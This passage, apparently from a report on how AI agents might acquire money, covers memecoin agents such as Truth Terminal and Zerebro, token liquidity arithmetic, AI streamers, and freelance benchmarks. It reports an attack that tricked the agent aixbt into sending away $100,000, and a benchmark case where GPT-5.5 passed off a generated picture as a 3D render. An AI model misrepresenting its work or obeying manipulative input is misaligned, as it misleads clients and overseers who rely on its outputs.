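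The bot seems to have influenced the price. When it briefly endorsed another coin, Russell, on 21 October, that coin reportedly gained about 30% within hours. According to the Blockworks timeline, GOAT stood out among millions of memecoins because buyers could tell themselves that AI agents had spent months building up to it. On that account, people bought GOAT partly because they believed an AI was behind it. Ayrey had publicly disclosed his own role, but that made a less exciting story.

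However, the bot's endorsements did not keep prices from falling. The Block later reported that the coins the bot had backed, including GOAT, had fallen by more than 10%.

### Why strangers gave tokens to a bot

GOAT trades on Solana, a different blockchain from Bitcoin, so the bot needed a second wallet to receive any. Arkham reports that an X user prompted the bot to create one, though humans had to set it up. The bot posted the address, and people quickly began sending tokens to it.

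Some of the people who sent tokens to Truth Terminal's wallet were fans, but many had a commercial motive. The wallet's contents were public, and by then thousands of traders were watching them, so promoters could advertise a new coin by sending it there. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* compares the wallet to a "billboard" and counts over 300 different tokens in it, most of them without real value.

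This advertising was cheap, as an invented example shows. A promoter issues a billion tokens and keeps 100 million, worth $5,000 on paper at a price of $0.00005 each. The promoter gives the bot 10 million of these, worth $500. If the bot mentions the coin and the price rises twentyfold, the promoter's remaining 90 million go from $4,500 to $90,000. On average, the gift pays for itself if the chance of this is better than about 1 in 170. Even if the promoter could turn only a tenth of the gain into cash, a chance of 1 in 17 would be enough. The $500 is also only a paper cost, because the promoter created the tokens for almost nothing.

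The plan worked for one coin, Fartcoin, which took its theme from the bot's posts and reached a market capitalisation of $2.4 billion in January 2025, according to Pirate Wires.

These gifts are windfalls, but they come close to payments for publicity, like free samples sent to a reviewer. The bot had the attention of a large audience, which was scarce and worth money, but it was bad at charging for that attention. Pirate Wires reports that the bot mentioned one token because an account had threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave. A promoter who could get a mention by making a threat did not need to send tokens.

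Ayrey eventually built a filter that reduced the bot's exchanges with cryptocurrency accounts. He could instead have sold mentions at a fixed price. Once the filter was in place, his choice limited this income as much as the bot's ability did.

### From a $400 million coin to an $832,000 holding

Early reports published within days of each other put the bot's wealth at anywhere from above $500,000 to above $800,000. Most of the difference comes from the price of GOAT. On 15 October, Arkham found about 1.93 million GOAT in the wallet, worth roughly $635,000, or 33 cents each. IQ.wiki lists the same number of tokens but values them at about $832,000, or 43 cents each, when GOAT's market capitalisation was above $400 million.

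Pump.fun coins normally have a supply of one billion, so the bot's share was

1.93 million ÷ 1,000 million = 0.193%

or about a fifth of one percent. A headline about an AI with a $400 million coin therefore overstated its holding by a factor of around 500. To be worth $1 million, the 1.93 million tokens had to trade at about 52 cents, which implies a market capitalisation of $518 million. At the later high of $1.3 billion they would have been worth $2.5 million.

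In this case the paper value may have been fairly close to what a seller could get, because a fifth of one percent is a small amount to sell in a busy market, unlike the 50 million tokens in the admirer's coin example. The greater risk was that traders would hear the bot was selling and sell too.

Truth Terminal supplied GOAT's theme and publicity but held only a small share, and other people took nearly all of the gains. A coin's creator can buy a large part of the supply at the start for very little money. If Truth Terminal had been able to issue GOAT itself and had kept 5%, that stake would have been worth $20 million on paper at the same market capitalisation.

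By January 2025 most of the bot's wealth was in other coins. Vasileva's *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* reports a portfolio of more than 500 tokens with a paper value of $43 million. The table combines her figures with the GOAT price on 23 January, about 32 cents, from CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus* (2025).

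| Holding in January 2025 | Paper value | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 BORI, a gift | over $25 million | 58% |
| 5.1 million Fartcoin, left after the sale | $7.4 million | 17% |
| About 5 million GOAT | $1.6 million | 4% |
| Everything else, some 500 tokens | about $9 million | 21% |

(Vasileva's article prints 5.1 billion Fartcoin, but at the stated price of $1.45 only 5.1 million tokens give the stated value.)

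So more than half of the fortune was a single gift, valued at about $278 per token. Vasileva adds that the bot's keepers could not easily sell the donated tokens without essentially killing the projects behind them. One BBC article gives the fortune's peak as both $50 million and $66 million. Both figures could be honest calculations, since the total would change by millions from one day to the next and would also depend on whether a token that hardly anyone trades was counted.

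### A hijacker in Ayrey's account

On 29 October 2024 somebody took over Ayrey's X account, used it to promote new coins, and sold those coins to his followers. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that the culprit was a man in Australia who gambled the proceeds away in online casinos. The money appears to have come from people who bought the coins, not from the bot's wallets.

Traders bought the hijacker's coin because the message came from the account of Ayrey, the man behind Truth Terminal, whom they trusted to know what the bot would back next. At least for a few hours, his name was enough to sell a coin without any message from the bot. That fits the view that the people around the bot made the money, although Ayrey's name had become valuable only because of the bot.

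### The Fartcoin sale and the Truth Collective

Accounts of who controlled the wallets differ, partly because they describe different dates. In an October 2024 post quoted on IQ.wiki, Ayrey wrote that the wallet was "managed by me" and would pass to a legal entity. In Andreessen's version, Ayrey gave the bot access to a wallet, which sounds more like shared control. By January 2025, according to ChainCatcher, a financial committee was discussing the assets with Ayrey. These accounts could all be true at different times, with Ayrey holding the keys first and later sharing the decisions with other people. Even if the bot could at some point have triggered a payment, Ayrey could have moved the money first.

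In early 2025 Ayrey set up a foundation, the Truth Collective, to hold the wallets and intellectual property connected with the bot. His announcement, which Odaily reproduces in translation, describes a kind of guardianship in which the foundation protects the bot from interference and helps with goals that still require people, until the bot can become a sovereign entity. CoinGape reports that he also recruited a council of people to act as the bot's agents and advocates, and as a source of training data. Pirate Wires adds that the bot can enter into contracts through human custodians.

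Tax was a more practical reason for the arrangement. Vasileva reports that lawyers looked for a way to assign the tokens to Truth Terminal without leaving Ayrey a huge tax bill based on their paper value. At a hypothetical tax rate of one third, he would owe about $14 million on $43 million of gifts, most of which he couldn't sell. His lawyers clearly thought the authorities might treat the bot's tokens as his.

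The largest known conversion of gifts into other assets took place on 21 January 2025. An anonymous buyer had offered to buy Fartcoin from the wallet in a private deal. The committee and Ayrey accepted on condition that the buyer would not sell in a way that disturbed the price. Jakobson, in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future*, quotes the condition that the tokens be "held responsibly". None of these reports describes the bot as having any part in the decision.

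Vasileva puts the amount at 15 million tokens. Amaral (2025), in *FARTCOIN Price Plummets as Terminal of Truths Dumps $25 Million*, values the sale at $25 million and reports that the price fell 13% after the news. The two figures agree, since a price of $1.45 after a 13% fall implies about $1.67 before it, and 15 million tokens at $1.67 come to $25 million. This suggests that the $25 million is the market price times the number of tokens. A buyer who takes so many at once, and promises to be careful about selling them, would usually expect a discount, so the proceeds may have been well below $25 million.

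Part of the proceeds went into GOAT. Around the same time, an unidentified trader swapped 902,374 Fartcoin, worth $1.2 million, for 3.07 million GOAT, and Vasileva writes that many observers suspected a connection with Truth Terminal. The amounts lend this some support, because the 1.93 million GOAT from October and the 3.07 million add up to 5 million, or 0.5% of the supply, the share she gives for the bot's holding in January. The match may be a coincidence, since fans could have sent more GOAT in the meantime.

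If the sale brought in anything near $25 million, the sums in this case were more serious than the early reports suggested. By the yardsticks used earlier, that would pay 250 skilled workers for a year, rent the fictional escaped AI's 2,000 chips for about 260 days, or cover a quarter of the assumed $100 million for training a frontier model. A purchase of GOAT moved money from one joke coin to another, which benefited everyone who already held GOAT but brought none of these uses any closer.

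Ayrey was one of those holders, so he had a personal stake in the coin whose endorsement he had approved. He promised to donate his own GOAT to the bot when circumstances allowed. It is not clear when he acquired it, and owning it doesn't prove that he acted for gain. But his interests matched the bot's apparent wishes, so the episode is a poor test of whether he would have carried out a wish that cost him money.

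The bot has repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all of its memecoin money, according to Pirate Wires. The offer changes little, because he or people he chose already controlled the money.

Little is known about what has happened to the fortune since then. The Grid, a directory of cryptocurrency projects, still listed Truth Terminal as active in July 2026 and described it as semi-autonomous. It also said that Loria, a framework meant to power the bot and a new version of Infinite Backrooms, was still in development. The entry gives no value for the holdings, and the January 2025 figures are no guide to their current value. GOAT had already lost about three quarters of its peak value by that month.

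### Dividing the credit

The human-hands view fits nearly everything that happened to the money once it existed. Ayrey and the committee decided where to keep it, when to sell and what to buy. The bot seems to have asked for only one purchase, the $1,000 image generator, which it bought from Ayrey. If acquiring capital means being able to spend it on one's own aims, Truth Terminal acquired very little.

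The same view explains less well why the money came. Before the bot, Ayrey's experiments were a hobby that had not made him rich, and buyers of GOAT wanted a coin with an AI behind it. A human comedian's joke might also have produced a successful coin, since many memecoins have no AI in them, but it would have had to compete with thousands of others without the AI connection that made GOAT famous.

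Someone else could clearly have created GOAT, since other people went on to make thousands of coins in the bot's honour. The individual donors were also replaceable. Andreessen would have been harder to replace, because few people could have brought so much attention so quickly to an account with a few dozen followers. Ayrey may have been the hardest to replace, because he produced the training data, made the lucky mistake, chose among the branches and built each tool after the bot generated a request for it.

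The case supports a substantial version of the easy-money view, though a narrower one than its supporters sometimes claim. A weak model with no business plan received a wallet, a grant, a coin and gifts of tokens from people who mostly did not know each other. It got them by being entertaining and saying what it wanted, and nobody had to be deceived. But its main helper had chosen to play along from the start, and most of the others hoped to profit from a market where people were already paying for jokes. The case shows that large sums can change hands around an AI, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI could make this happen on purpose.

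The moving-limits view can explain the gaps that people had to fill. The bot invented an address, could not issue a token and gave in to a threat about a microwave. Better software could have fixed the first two problems in 2024, and a better model might have ignored the threat. But these failings did the bot little harm because somebody always stepped in, and the most important restriction was Ayrey's control of the keys. A more capable model in the same position might have issued its own coin and kept a larger share, but it would still have needed Ayrey's consent to spend the proceeds.

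## Tokens, tips and subscriptions: whether the windfall could be repeated

Truth Terminal's success could be repeated for about three months, at least in market value. Two weeks after GOAT appeared, other people were launching agents with their own coins. By January 2025 the biggest of these coins had a market capitalisation above $2.6 billion, twice GOAT's peak.

A stranger had created GOAT, and Truth Terminal held only a small share of it. Most of the people behind later agents planned for a token, which gave them a better chance of keeping some of the gains.

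### ai16z, a fund with an AI figurehead

The developer Shaw Walters launched ai16z in October 2024 as an investment fund that an AI would manage. The name was a play on a16z, the usual abbreviation for Marc Andreessen's firm, and the agent was a chatbot modelled on Andreessen's writings. According to The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* (2024), the fund used Daos.fun, a website where people pool cryptocurrency in exchange for tokens. A manager trades with the pool for a fixed period. If the fund does well, holders can exchange their tokens for a share of its assets, or sell them to anyone who will pay more.

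The agent was supposed to take investment tips from token holders. It would track how much each person's advice would have earned, and give more weight to people with a good record and those with more tokens. This was still a plan when the money arrived. In its notes from the first days, ai16z (2024) promised that the agent would trade by itself "in the near future".

Three days after the launch, the fund held about $1 million of assets, mostly a token connected with another of Walters's bots. Andreessen, whose $50,000 had started Truth Terminal's rise, then helped this agent too, with two jokes about it on X. The fund's market capitalisation briefly reached $96.6 million, when buyers were paying about $97 for each dollar in the fund, and then fell by almost half.

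The gap between price and assets did not close as the fund grew. Blockworks' *Making sense of the AI agent meta* reports assets of $23.4 million against a market capitalisation of $1.4 billion. Someone who bought at that price and waited to redeem the tokens would have broken even only if the manager had multiplied the assets sixtyfold before the fund was due to expire, a year after its launch. Few buyers can have expected such a gain from the agent's investing, so most were presumably hoping to sell to somebody else. The Block's *Competing AI agent tokens within ai16z community cause debate as prices whipsaw* notes that large gaps were common among such funds.

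The project did have a regular source of income. According to ai16z's *X Space 10-27-24* (2024), the fund charged a 1% management fee and took a share of profits. On $23.4 million, a yearly fee of 1% would come to $234,000, enough to pay two skilled workers. But the project used both to buy DegenAI, the token of its sister trading bot, and speculators could abandon that token just as quickly.

In November 2024, Walters's endorsement of one of two nearly identical coins moved the prices of both. The coins shared the name and character of Eliza, the mascot of the software on which ai16z ran. On 9 November Walters wrote that ai16z would not issue an Eliza coin, but that other developers could. Unknown developers did so a week later, and by 19 November their coin had a market capitalisation of roughly $50 million. That day Walters endorsed a different Eliza coin, whose creators had pledged a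 valuable share of it to ai16z's treasury, CoinDesk (2024) reported. Claim Depot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm*, which summarises a later lawsuit, reports that the new coin rose above $80 million within an hour and that the old one fell by about 87%.

The main token peaked on 2 January 2025, and by March it had lost 92% of its value. The project changed its name to ElizaOS at the request of Andreessen's firm, and late in 2025 it replaced the old token with a new one. In April 2026 an investor sued, alleging among other things that people had been running the supposedly autonomous agent and that insiders had received 40% of the new tokens. A core developer called the suit baseless and said in a community update (ElizaOS, 2026) that the team had code to prove it had built what it promised.

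In August 2026, according to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026), Walters settled by handing over the remaining treasury, so no court decided who was right. He called the claim ridiculous but said that the project "didn't have the capital to legally fight it". Nineteen months earlier, the token's market capitalisation had been $2.6 billion. The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'* puts its remaining value at about $305,000, though this may cover only old tokens that holders never exchanged for the new ones.

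### The Virtuals influencer Luna, and aixbt

Luna is an animated influencer who streams around the clock and posts on social media. She started out in a virtual K-pop group, before she had a token. Virtuals Protocol, a company with a platform for launching agents, is behind her, along with a team of twelve that includes 3D modellers, marketers and software engineers.

A new agent on Virtuals gets a token, which at first sells on a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price with every purchase. Once the token reaches a target value, it moves to an automated exchange, where it trades against the platform's own token. According to Blockworks, creators also need the platform's token to launch agents and run their models. Virtuals therefore benefits from each new agent whether or not the agent finds an audience, so its position is much safer than the creators'.

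Fans can tip the influencer in her own token, LUNA, to make her dance or change her outfit. This is closer to earning than the gifts Truth Terminal received, since the fan gets something in return. Unlike tips in dollars, tips in LUNA affect the token's price. Fans raise it slightly when they buy the tokens they need, and the team lowers it again when it sells them. If the team keeps the tokens, the tip's value depends on LUNA's later price.

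Solana Compass, a website about the Solana blockchain, claims that within months Luna was making about $1.2 million a month in tips. It offers no evidence, and the figure is hard to believe. At that rate, Luna would earn $14.4 million a year in tips, more than twice the total value of all LUNA tokens in 2026, which Zerion's *Luna by Virtuals (LUNA)* put at $6.24 million.

The same Solana Compass profile reports that she began tipping people from her own wallet on 26 October 2024 and paid another agent a dollar an image for artwork. These payments show that software can send small sums without a person approving each one, but they are also cheap publicity for the token.

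Her best offer came from Story Protocol, a cryptocurrency project backed by Andreessen's firm. In December 2024 it announced that it was hiring her to run its X account for $365,000 a year. ChainCatcher's *Annual salary of $365,000, Story Protocol hired an AI Agent* (2024) describes the post as an internship. The salary is exactly $1,000 a day and looks chosen for a headline. The announcement doesn't prove that she worked the full year or that Story Protocol paid for it. If it did pay, this would be the clearest case of a customer buying work from a token agent, though Story Protocol was in the same industry and had its own reasons to be seen hiring an AI.

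The agent aixbt had a more practical product: investment ideas drawn from large amounts of social media data about cryptocurrencies. Blockworks called it "incidentally bullish on everything". Recommending everything gives clients little help in choosing, but most of the recommendations will look good in a rising market. That may have been enough in late 2024, when nearly all of its readers hoped for good news about something they owned.

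A research service such as aixbt could in principle support itself on fees from readers, who would leave if the advice was bad. Blockworks instead places aixbt among the agents competing with the Virtuals influencer Luna for speculators' money. Marino and Juels report that an attacker tricked aixbt into sending away $100,000 in ether, so it did control a substantial sum at some point.

### Zerebro and the founders' 17%

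Zerebro was an agent that posted on social media and made digital art. *Memes, Markets, and Machines* (2024), a paper about the project, describes it as operating autonomously on several platforms, generating images and arranging their sale on a blockchain. Its token, ZEREBRO, peaked at $0.79 on 2 January 2025, according to CoinMarketCap's *Zerebro price*. At that price, the supply of one billion tokens had a market capitalisation of $787 million.

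*Beckwith v. Yu* (2026), a proposed class action in a New York federal court, gives a very different description. Jonathan Beckwith, an investor, alleges that the founders, Jeffy Yu and Agustín Cortes, never had a working autonomous agent. He says people had to configure, script and supervise everything the agent appeared to do, and that it had no independent control over any wallet. No court has ruled on his claims, but anyone can check many of the payments he cites on a public ledger.

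Beckwith says that the founders obtained about 170.6 million tokens, or 17% of the supply, before the public could buy any. Those tokens would have cost about $7,700 at the lowest price CoinMarketCap records, and at the peak they were worth $134 million on paper. He alleges that the founders then split their tokens among many wallets and traded from them, so that the market looked busy to outsiders. His investigators traced more than $12 million from the wallets to exchanges and to services that move funds between blockchains. He estimates that $50 million was taken out in total, but that figure is extrapolated and deserves less weight.

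Some of Beckwith's details also need more explanation. He writes that ten wallets each received 22,991 tokens and made around $200,000 in trading profits in under two weeks. Even at the highest price ever recorded, 22,991 tokens were worth only about $18,000. The wallets must have had other funds, or have traded the same small stake repeatedly and very successfully.

If Beckwith is right about the technology, Zerebro is the best evidence among the imitators for the human-hands view, because its token would have reached $787 million with hardly any agent behind it. Buyers were paying for autonomy but couldn't tell whether they were getting it, since a person typing an agent's posts produces much the same feed as an agent writing its own. Lazar recalls that GOAT's price plummeted when someone wrongly concluded from a spelling mistake that Truth Terminal wasn't really an AI. Operators therefore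 had a strong incentive to overstate what their agents did alone, and their claims from this period deserve some suspicion even where nobody has sued.

### What 5% of a token would fetch

Suppose an agent or its operator owned 5% of ZEREBRO in 2026. Solana Compass lists a market capitalisation of $20.96 million, so the holding would be worth $1.048 million on paper. The same page lists $1.07 million in available liquidity. Assume this is all in one pool of the kind described earlier, half in tokens and half in dollars, and ignore fees.

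Let the pool contain T tokens and D dollars. Since T × D stays constant, the pool must hold TD/(T + s) dollars after someone sells s tokens. The seller receives the difference:

D − TD/(T + s) = D × s/(T + s)

The price before the sale is D/T. If x is the paper value of the tokens for sale, which is s × D/T, the formula becomes

proceeds = D × x/(D + x)

Here D is $535,000 and x is $1,048,000, so the seller gets about $354,000, or 34% of the paper value. The sale cuts the price by 89% and the market capitalisation from $20.96 million to about $2.4 million.

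A second holder who sold another 5% immediately afterwards would get only about $72,000. Together, sellers could never take out more than the $535,000 in the pool, which is 2.6% of the market capitalisation, however many tokens they sold. By the same formula, a holding whose paper value equals the dollars in the pool sells for half of those dollars, and one worth many times more on paper sells for nearly all of them.

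This result assumes a single sale into a single pool, and a patient seller could do better. When the pool's price collapses, traders buy the cheap tokens and sell them wherever the price is still higher, which puts dollars back into the pool. ZEREBRO also trades on conventional exchanges. CoinMarketCap showed $6.84 million of trading in 24 hours, compared with the $92,230 that Solana Compass listed on a different day. If the larger volume came from independent buyers, the holder could sell 5% over a few weeks without lowering the price much. But other traders can spot a large, steady seller on a public ledger, and may sell too.

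An agent that needs money within days should plan on roughly the $354,000, which would still cover 40 years of running costs at a dollar an hour. Even an unfashionable token can therefore finance a modest agent, provided the agent owns a large share of it and controls the wallet.

### Why the tokens fell together

AI16Z, the token of an investment fund, and ZEREBRO, the token of an artist-chatbot, reached their highest prices on the same day, when their combined market capitalisation was about $3.4 billion. In 2026 the remaining AI16Z and all the ZEREBRO were together worth less than $30 million, under 1% of the peak. The shared peak suggests that the same speculators were moving into agent tokens as a group, and later out of them, rather than judging each token by what its agent achieved.

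Competition was one cause. In October 2024 a buyer who wanted an AI coin had few to choose from. Two or three months later, Blockworks listed rival chatbots, at least half a dozen platforms for launching more, and several software frameworks, each with its own token. Two new platforms had produced at least six AI investment funds in about a week, which together had raised around $1 million. ai16z alone had held that much three days after its launch. The newer funds had no famous namesake, and the idea of a fund run by an AI was no longer new.

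The fall in the wider market was another cause. The Defiant's *Eliza Labs Files Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's X* says AI16Z had fallen to $100 million by that point in 2025, along with other agent tokens and memecoins generally. Coins with no connection to AI fell too, so fading novelty cannot be the whole explanation. It's hard to say how much each cause contributed, because speculative markets tend to fall just when their latest idea has become commonplace.

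Beckwith's complaint alleges that Yu faked his own death in May 2025, and that a coin launched in his memory briefly reached a market capitalisation of about $100 million before losing over 99% of it. ai16z had roughly the same peak capitalisation after Andreessen's posts. This time a story about a man drew the buyers, which suggests that buyers would pay this much for almost any sufficiently strange event.

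The easy-money view implied that windfalls would repeat and that better models would attract bigger ones. The first prediction held for a few months, but the second did badly. Language models improved enormously between January 2025 and the summer of 2026, while the tokens of the best-known agents lost nearly all their value. The framework behind ai16z stayed in active development throughout, yet its token still became almost worthless. The human-hands prediction, that windfalls would last as long as the novelty and the speculative market did, was more accurate.

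Occasional windfalls may still happen. Marino and Juels mention Lobstar Wilde, an agent running on OpenClaw, a freely available program for running AI agents. In 2026 it accidentally sent somebody tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip. It must therefore have held at least $450,000 on paper, not far below the value of Truth Terminal's GOAT in the first week. Marino and Juels also write that the transfer raised the price of SOL, Solana's main currency, by 32%. That can hardly be right, since SOL is one of the largest cryptocurrencies. A jump of that size would be more plausible for a small memecoin. The case is known because of the mistake, so it doesn't show how many other agents held similar sums, or held nothing.

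### Subscriptions in ordinary money

Neuro-sama is an AI character who plays video games and talks with viewers on the livestreaming website Twitch. Her developer, known as Vedal, runs the channel and often appears with her. She has been streaming since December 2022, well before the first agent tokens, and viewers have bought enough subscriptions to set Twitch records.

Subscriptions are a much better source of income than tokens for anyone with bills to pay. The viewer pays ordinary money for a month of entertainment and does not need to find a later buyer. The channel can spend that money without pushing down a token's price.

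An agent also needs few subscribers to cover its running costs. Suppose each pays $5 a month and the platform keeps half. At a running cost of one dollar an hour, or $720 a month, an AI streamer would break even with 288 subscribers. If it also had to pay a full-time developer $100,000 a year, it would need about 3,600. The developer's salary would be more than nine tenths of the total cost, so whether such a channel makes a profit depends mostly on how much human work it needs.

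Subscribers also leave, but usually not all at once. If 5% cancelled each month and nobody replaced them, the channel would still have 54% of its subscribers after a year, whereas AI16Z lost 92% of its value in under three months.

Neuro-sama shows that an audience can keep paying for a performer for years, knowing it is an AI. She is weaker evidence that an AI could set up such an income by itself. Vedal built her, keeps improving her and is part of the show, so viewers may be paying for both of them. Twitch also pays the channel's owner, so the subscription money goes to Vedal, who can decide how much of it to spend on her.

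## Freelance work: whether agents can earn from clients

Neuro-sama's subscribers pay to watch an AI, but freelance clients mostly care about the work they receive, such as a cleaned-up spreadsheet. We now have good evidence of how well agents do freelance jobs, but nearly all of it comes from tests in which nobody paid them. Few cases outside the tests are well known, and people took some of the decisive steps in each.

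### From a finished job to a payment

Freelance platforms such as Upwork match clients with workers and handle the money. Skill at the work is only part of what a freelancer needs there. An agent, or its operator, has to get through six steps:

1. **Account.** The platform asks who the freelancer is and may demand an identity document.
2. **Platform rules.** Platforms restrict automated bidding and messaging, and can suspend an account if its registered owner isn't the one using it.
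3. **Bidding.** The freelancer has to find suitable jobs and persuade clients, often against many rivals. Upwork also charges for most bids.
4. **Reputation.** Clients look at ratings and past jobs, which a new account doesn't have.
5. **Acceptance.** The client checks the work and may ask for changes, refuse it or open a dispute.
6. **Payout.** The platform deducts its fee and pays the account's owner, usually through a bank or payment company with an identity check of its own.

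An operator can lend an agent an account and a track record, but the platform then pays the operator.

Reputation is a high barrier for new freelancers. The 358 Upwork freelancers recruited for *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) had completed an average of 89 earlier jobs. The barrier may be getting a little lower. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes UCLA research that followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to early 2026. In the kinds of work most exposed to language models, ratings, education and job history together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. This helps newcomers who charge low rates, but established freelancers keep most of their advantage.

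### SWE-Lancer and its notional $403,000

SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI published in February 2025, was one of the first tests to measure agents' freelance skill in dollars. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), it contains over 1,400 software tasks from Upwork, for which clients had paid more than $1 million in total.

In some tasks the model wrote code, from small repairs to new features worth up to $32,000. Automated tests, which experienced engineers had verified three times, checked the finished program. In the other tasks the model acted as a manager and picked the best of several technical proposals. Its answer counted as correct if it matched the original manager's choice.

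Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now long out of date, passed 26.2% of the coding tasks and 44.9% of the managerial ones. Its notional earnings were about $403,000, or some 40% of the money on offer.

But part of the sum is credit for choosing proposals, which the client's own managers had done, so a freelancer probably couldn't have charged for it. The model also received every job without bidding, and it lost nothing when it failed. On a real platform, a freelancer whose code failed nearly three times out of four would soon have no clients.

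### The Remote Labor Index, from 2.5% to 15.8%

Software suits agents unusually well, because a program can often test whether code works. The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work, including architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis. To build it, Mazeika and colleagues bought samples of past work from freelancers for an average of $41 each. Each sample included the brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. After checking and cleaning, 240 projects remained, most from Upwork freelancers. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $632.60.

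An agent gets the brief and the files and submits its own version of the work. Three human evaluators compare that version with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average and agreed 94.4% of the time. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the majority finds the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

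In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Its notional earnings were $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. That is 1.2%, compared with 40% in SWE-Lancer, even though SWE-Lancer tested older agents. The different kind of work probably explains most of the gap, and the stricter grading some of it.

Of the agents' deliverables, 45.6% were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had corrupted or unusable files, and 14.8% had parts that did not match. One deliverable could have several faults. Agents handed in eight-second videos when the client wanted eight minutes, and a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents' inability to check their own work, especially when it has to be seen or heard. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report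 writing and code for interactive charts.

The scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Those are the three highest scores in the full ranking, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and frontier models released since may well do better. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5 a slightly higher 16.1%.)

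A score of 15.8% means 38 of the 240 projects. If these projects were a random sample of such work, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, so Fable 5's lead over the agents of 2025 is far too large to be due to chance.

Some of the sixfold rise comes from a better set-up rather than better models. The newer agents had over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a bigger budget. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent the work back until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. An operator could use the same set-up, so the results are still a fair measure of what an agent can achieve.

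The extra budget matters for profit. An agent's maximum spending per project, divided by its automation rate, gives an upper limit on the computing cost per acceptable result.

| Agent | Automation rate | Spending cap per project | Most that one acceptable result could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (2025) | 2.5% | $30 | $1,200 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $50 | $800 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $50 | $600 |
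| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $949 |

Many projects will have cost less than the cap, so the true figures are lower. Still, the agent with the highest score may not be the cheapest way to get a finished project. For three of the four agents, the upper limit is above $632.60, the average cost of a project when a person did it.

The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates stayed flat, or even rose slightly, as the time a professional had needed for the job increased. This doesn't fit the moving-limits view as stated earlier, which implied that agents would manage short jobs first and longer ones as they became more reliable. The limits are clearly moving, but the length of a job is a poor guide to whether agents can do it. They still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finish in minutes some coding and digital art jobs that would take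 a person hours.

The Center also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. It tuned the judge on older models until its overall pass rate matched the human one, then applied it to newer models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators had accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a bathroom in 3D and supply realistic pictures of it. It built a crude 3D model and made the good-looking picture with an image generator, which a reviewer could discover only by opening the 3D file.

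This is a serious problem for an agent working without a person. If it can't tell its good work from its bad, it will send both to clients, and its account will receive the complaints.

Qu and colleagues cite the index as a demonstration of agents completing freelance projects on Upwork. This could easily mislead, because the agents worked on copies of old jobs, not for live clients. The test begins after the bidding and only simulates acceptance of the finished work. It also leaves out teamwork and jobs that require talking to the client, such as tutoring. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect scores on this and similar tests to track real usefulness, but warn that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that an AI could take over a whole profession.

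### Upwork's tests on simple jobs

Upwork ran a test on work that should have been much easier. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 322 simple jobs, each with a fixed price and a single deadline, that freelancers had completed and clients had paid for. Nine tenths of the budgets were between $10 and $200, according to Upwork.

Experienced freelancers wrote a checklist of 5 to 20 requirements for each job, then graded the agents' work against it. A job counted as complete only if the work met every requirement marked critical or important. When an agent failed, it could try again using the freelancer's comments.

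| Model | Completed alone | Completed after one round of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% |

Upwork announced that human help raised job completion by "up to 70%", and VentureBeat's *Upwork study shows AI agents excel with human partners* repeated the figure. That figure is the relative increase for GPT-5, whose completion rate rose by 14 percentage points. Even with help, GPT-5 failed two thirds of its jobs.

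Success varied widely by type of job. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 68% of web and software jobs alone and 84% with feedback, but only 21% of administrative jobs alone and 27% with feedback. Financial reports were a particular weakness, accounting for 3.4% of all requirements but 7.5% of failed ones.

The details of the test suggest that it underestimated the agents. They had no web access, but two of the sample jobs that Upwork published, copying bank listings from a website and finding marketing managers' email addresses, could not be done properly without it. Some checklists also seem to describe one particular finished product. The checklist for a medical blog post requires the title "3 Causes of Obesity That Go Beyond How Much You Eat", though the client had asked only for a post of 500 words with three keywords. On the other hand, the agents received the checklist along with the job, and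 few clients provide one.

Upwork makes money when people hire freelancers, so it has an interest in finding that agents need them. The grades from this test may be too harsh, but the feedback result is plausible because an expert's comments would usually help. Upwork (2025) adds that simple jobs like these make up less than 6% of the value of the work on its platform, so even an agent that completed all of them would be competing for a small part of the market.

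### Devin's job on Upwork

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer. According to Futurism's *Blame Devin*, Cognition claimed in a launch video that Devin could "make money taking on messy tasks" on Upwork.

The job in the video was real. According to 80 Level's *First AI Software Engineer Creators Are Accused of Lying*, the client asked for instructions on how to run some existing AI models from a public code repository. Devin instead ran the models itself and produced sample results.

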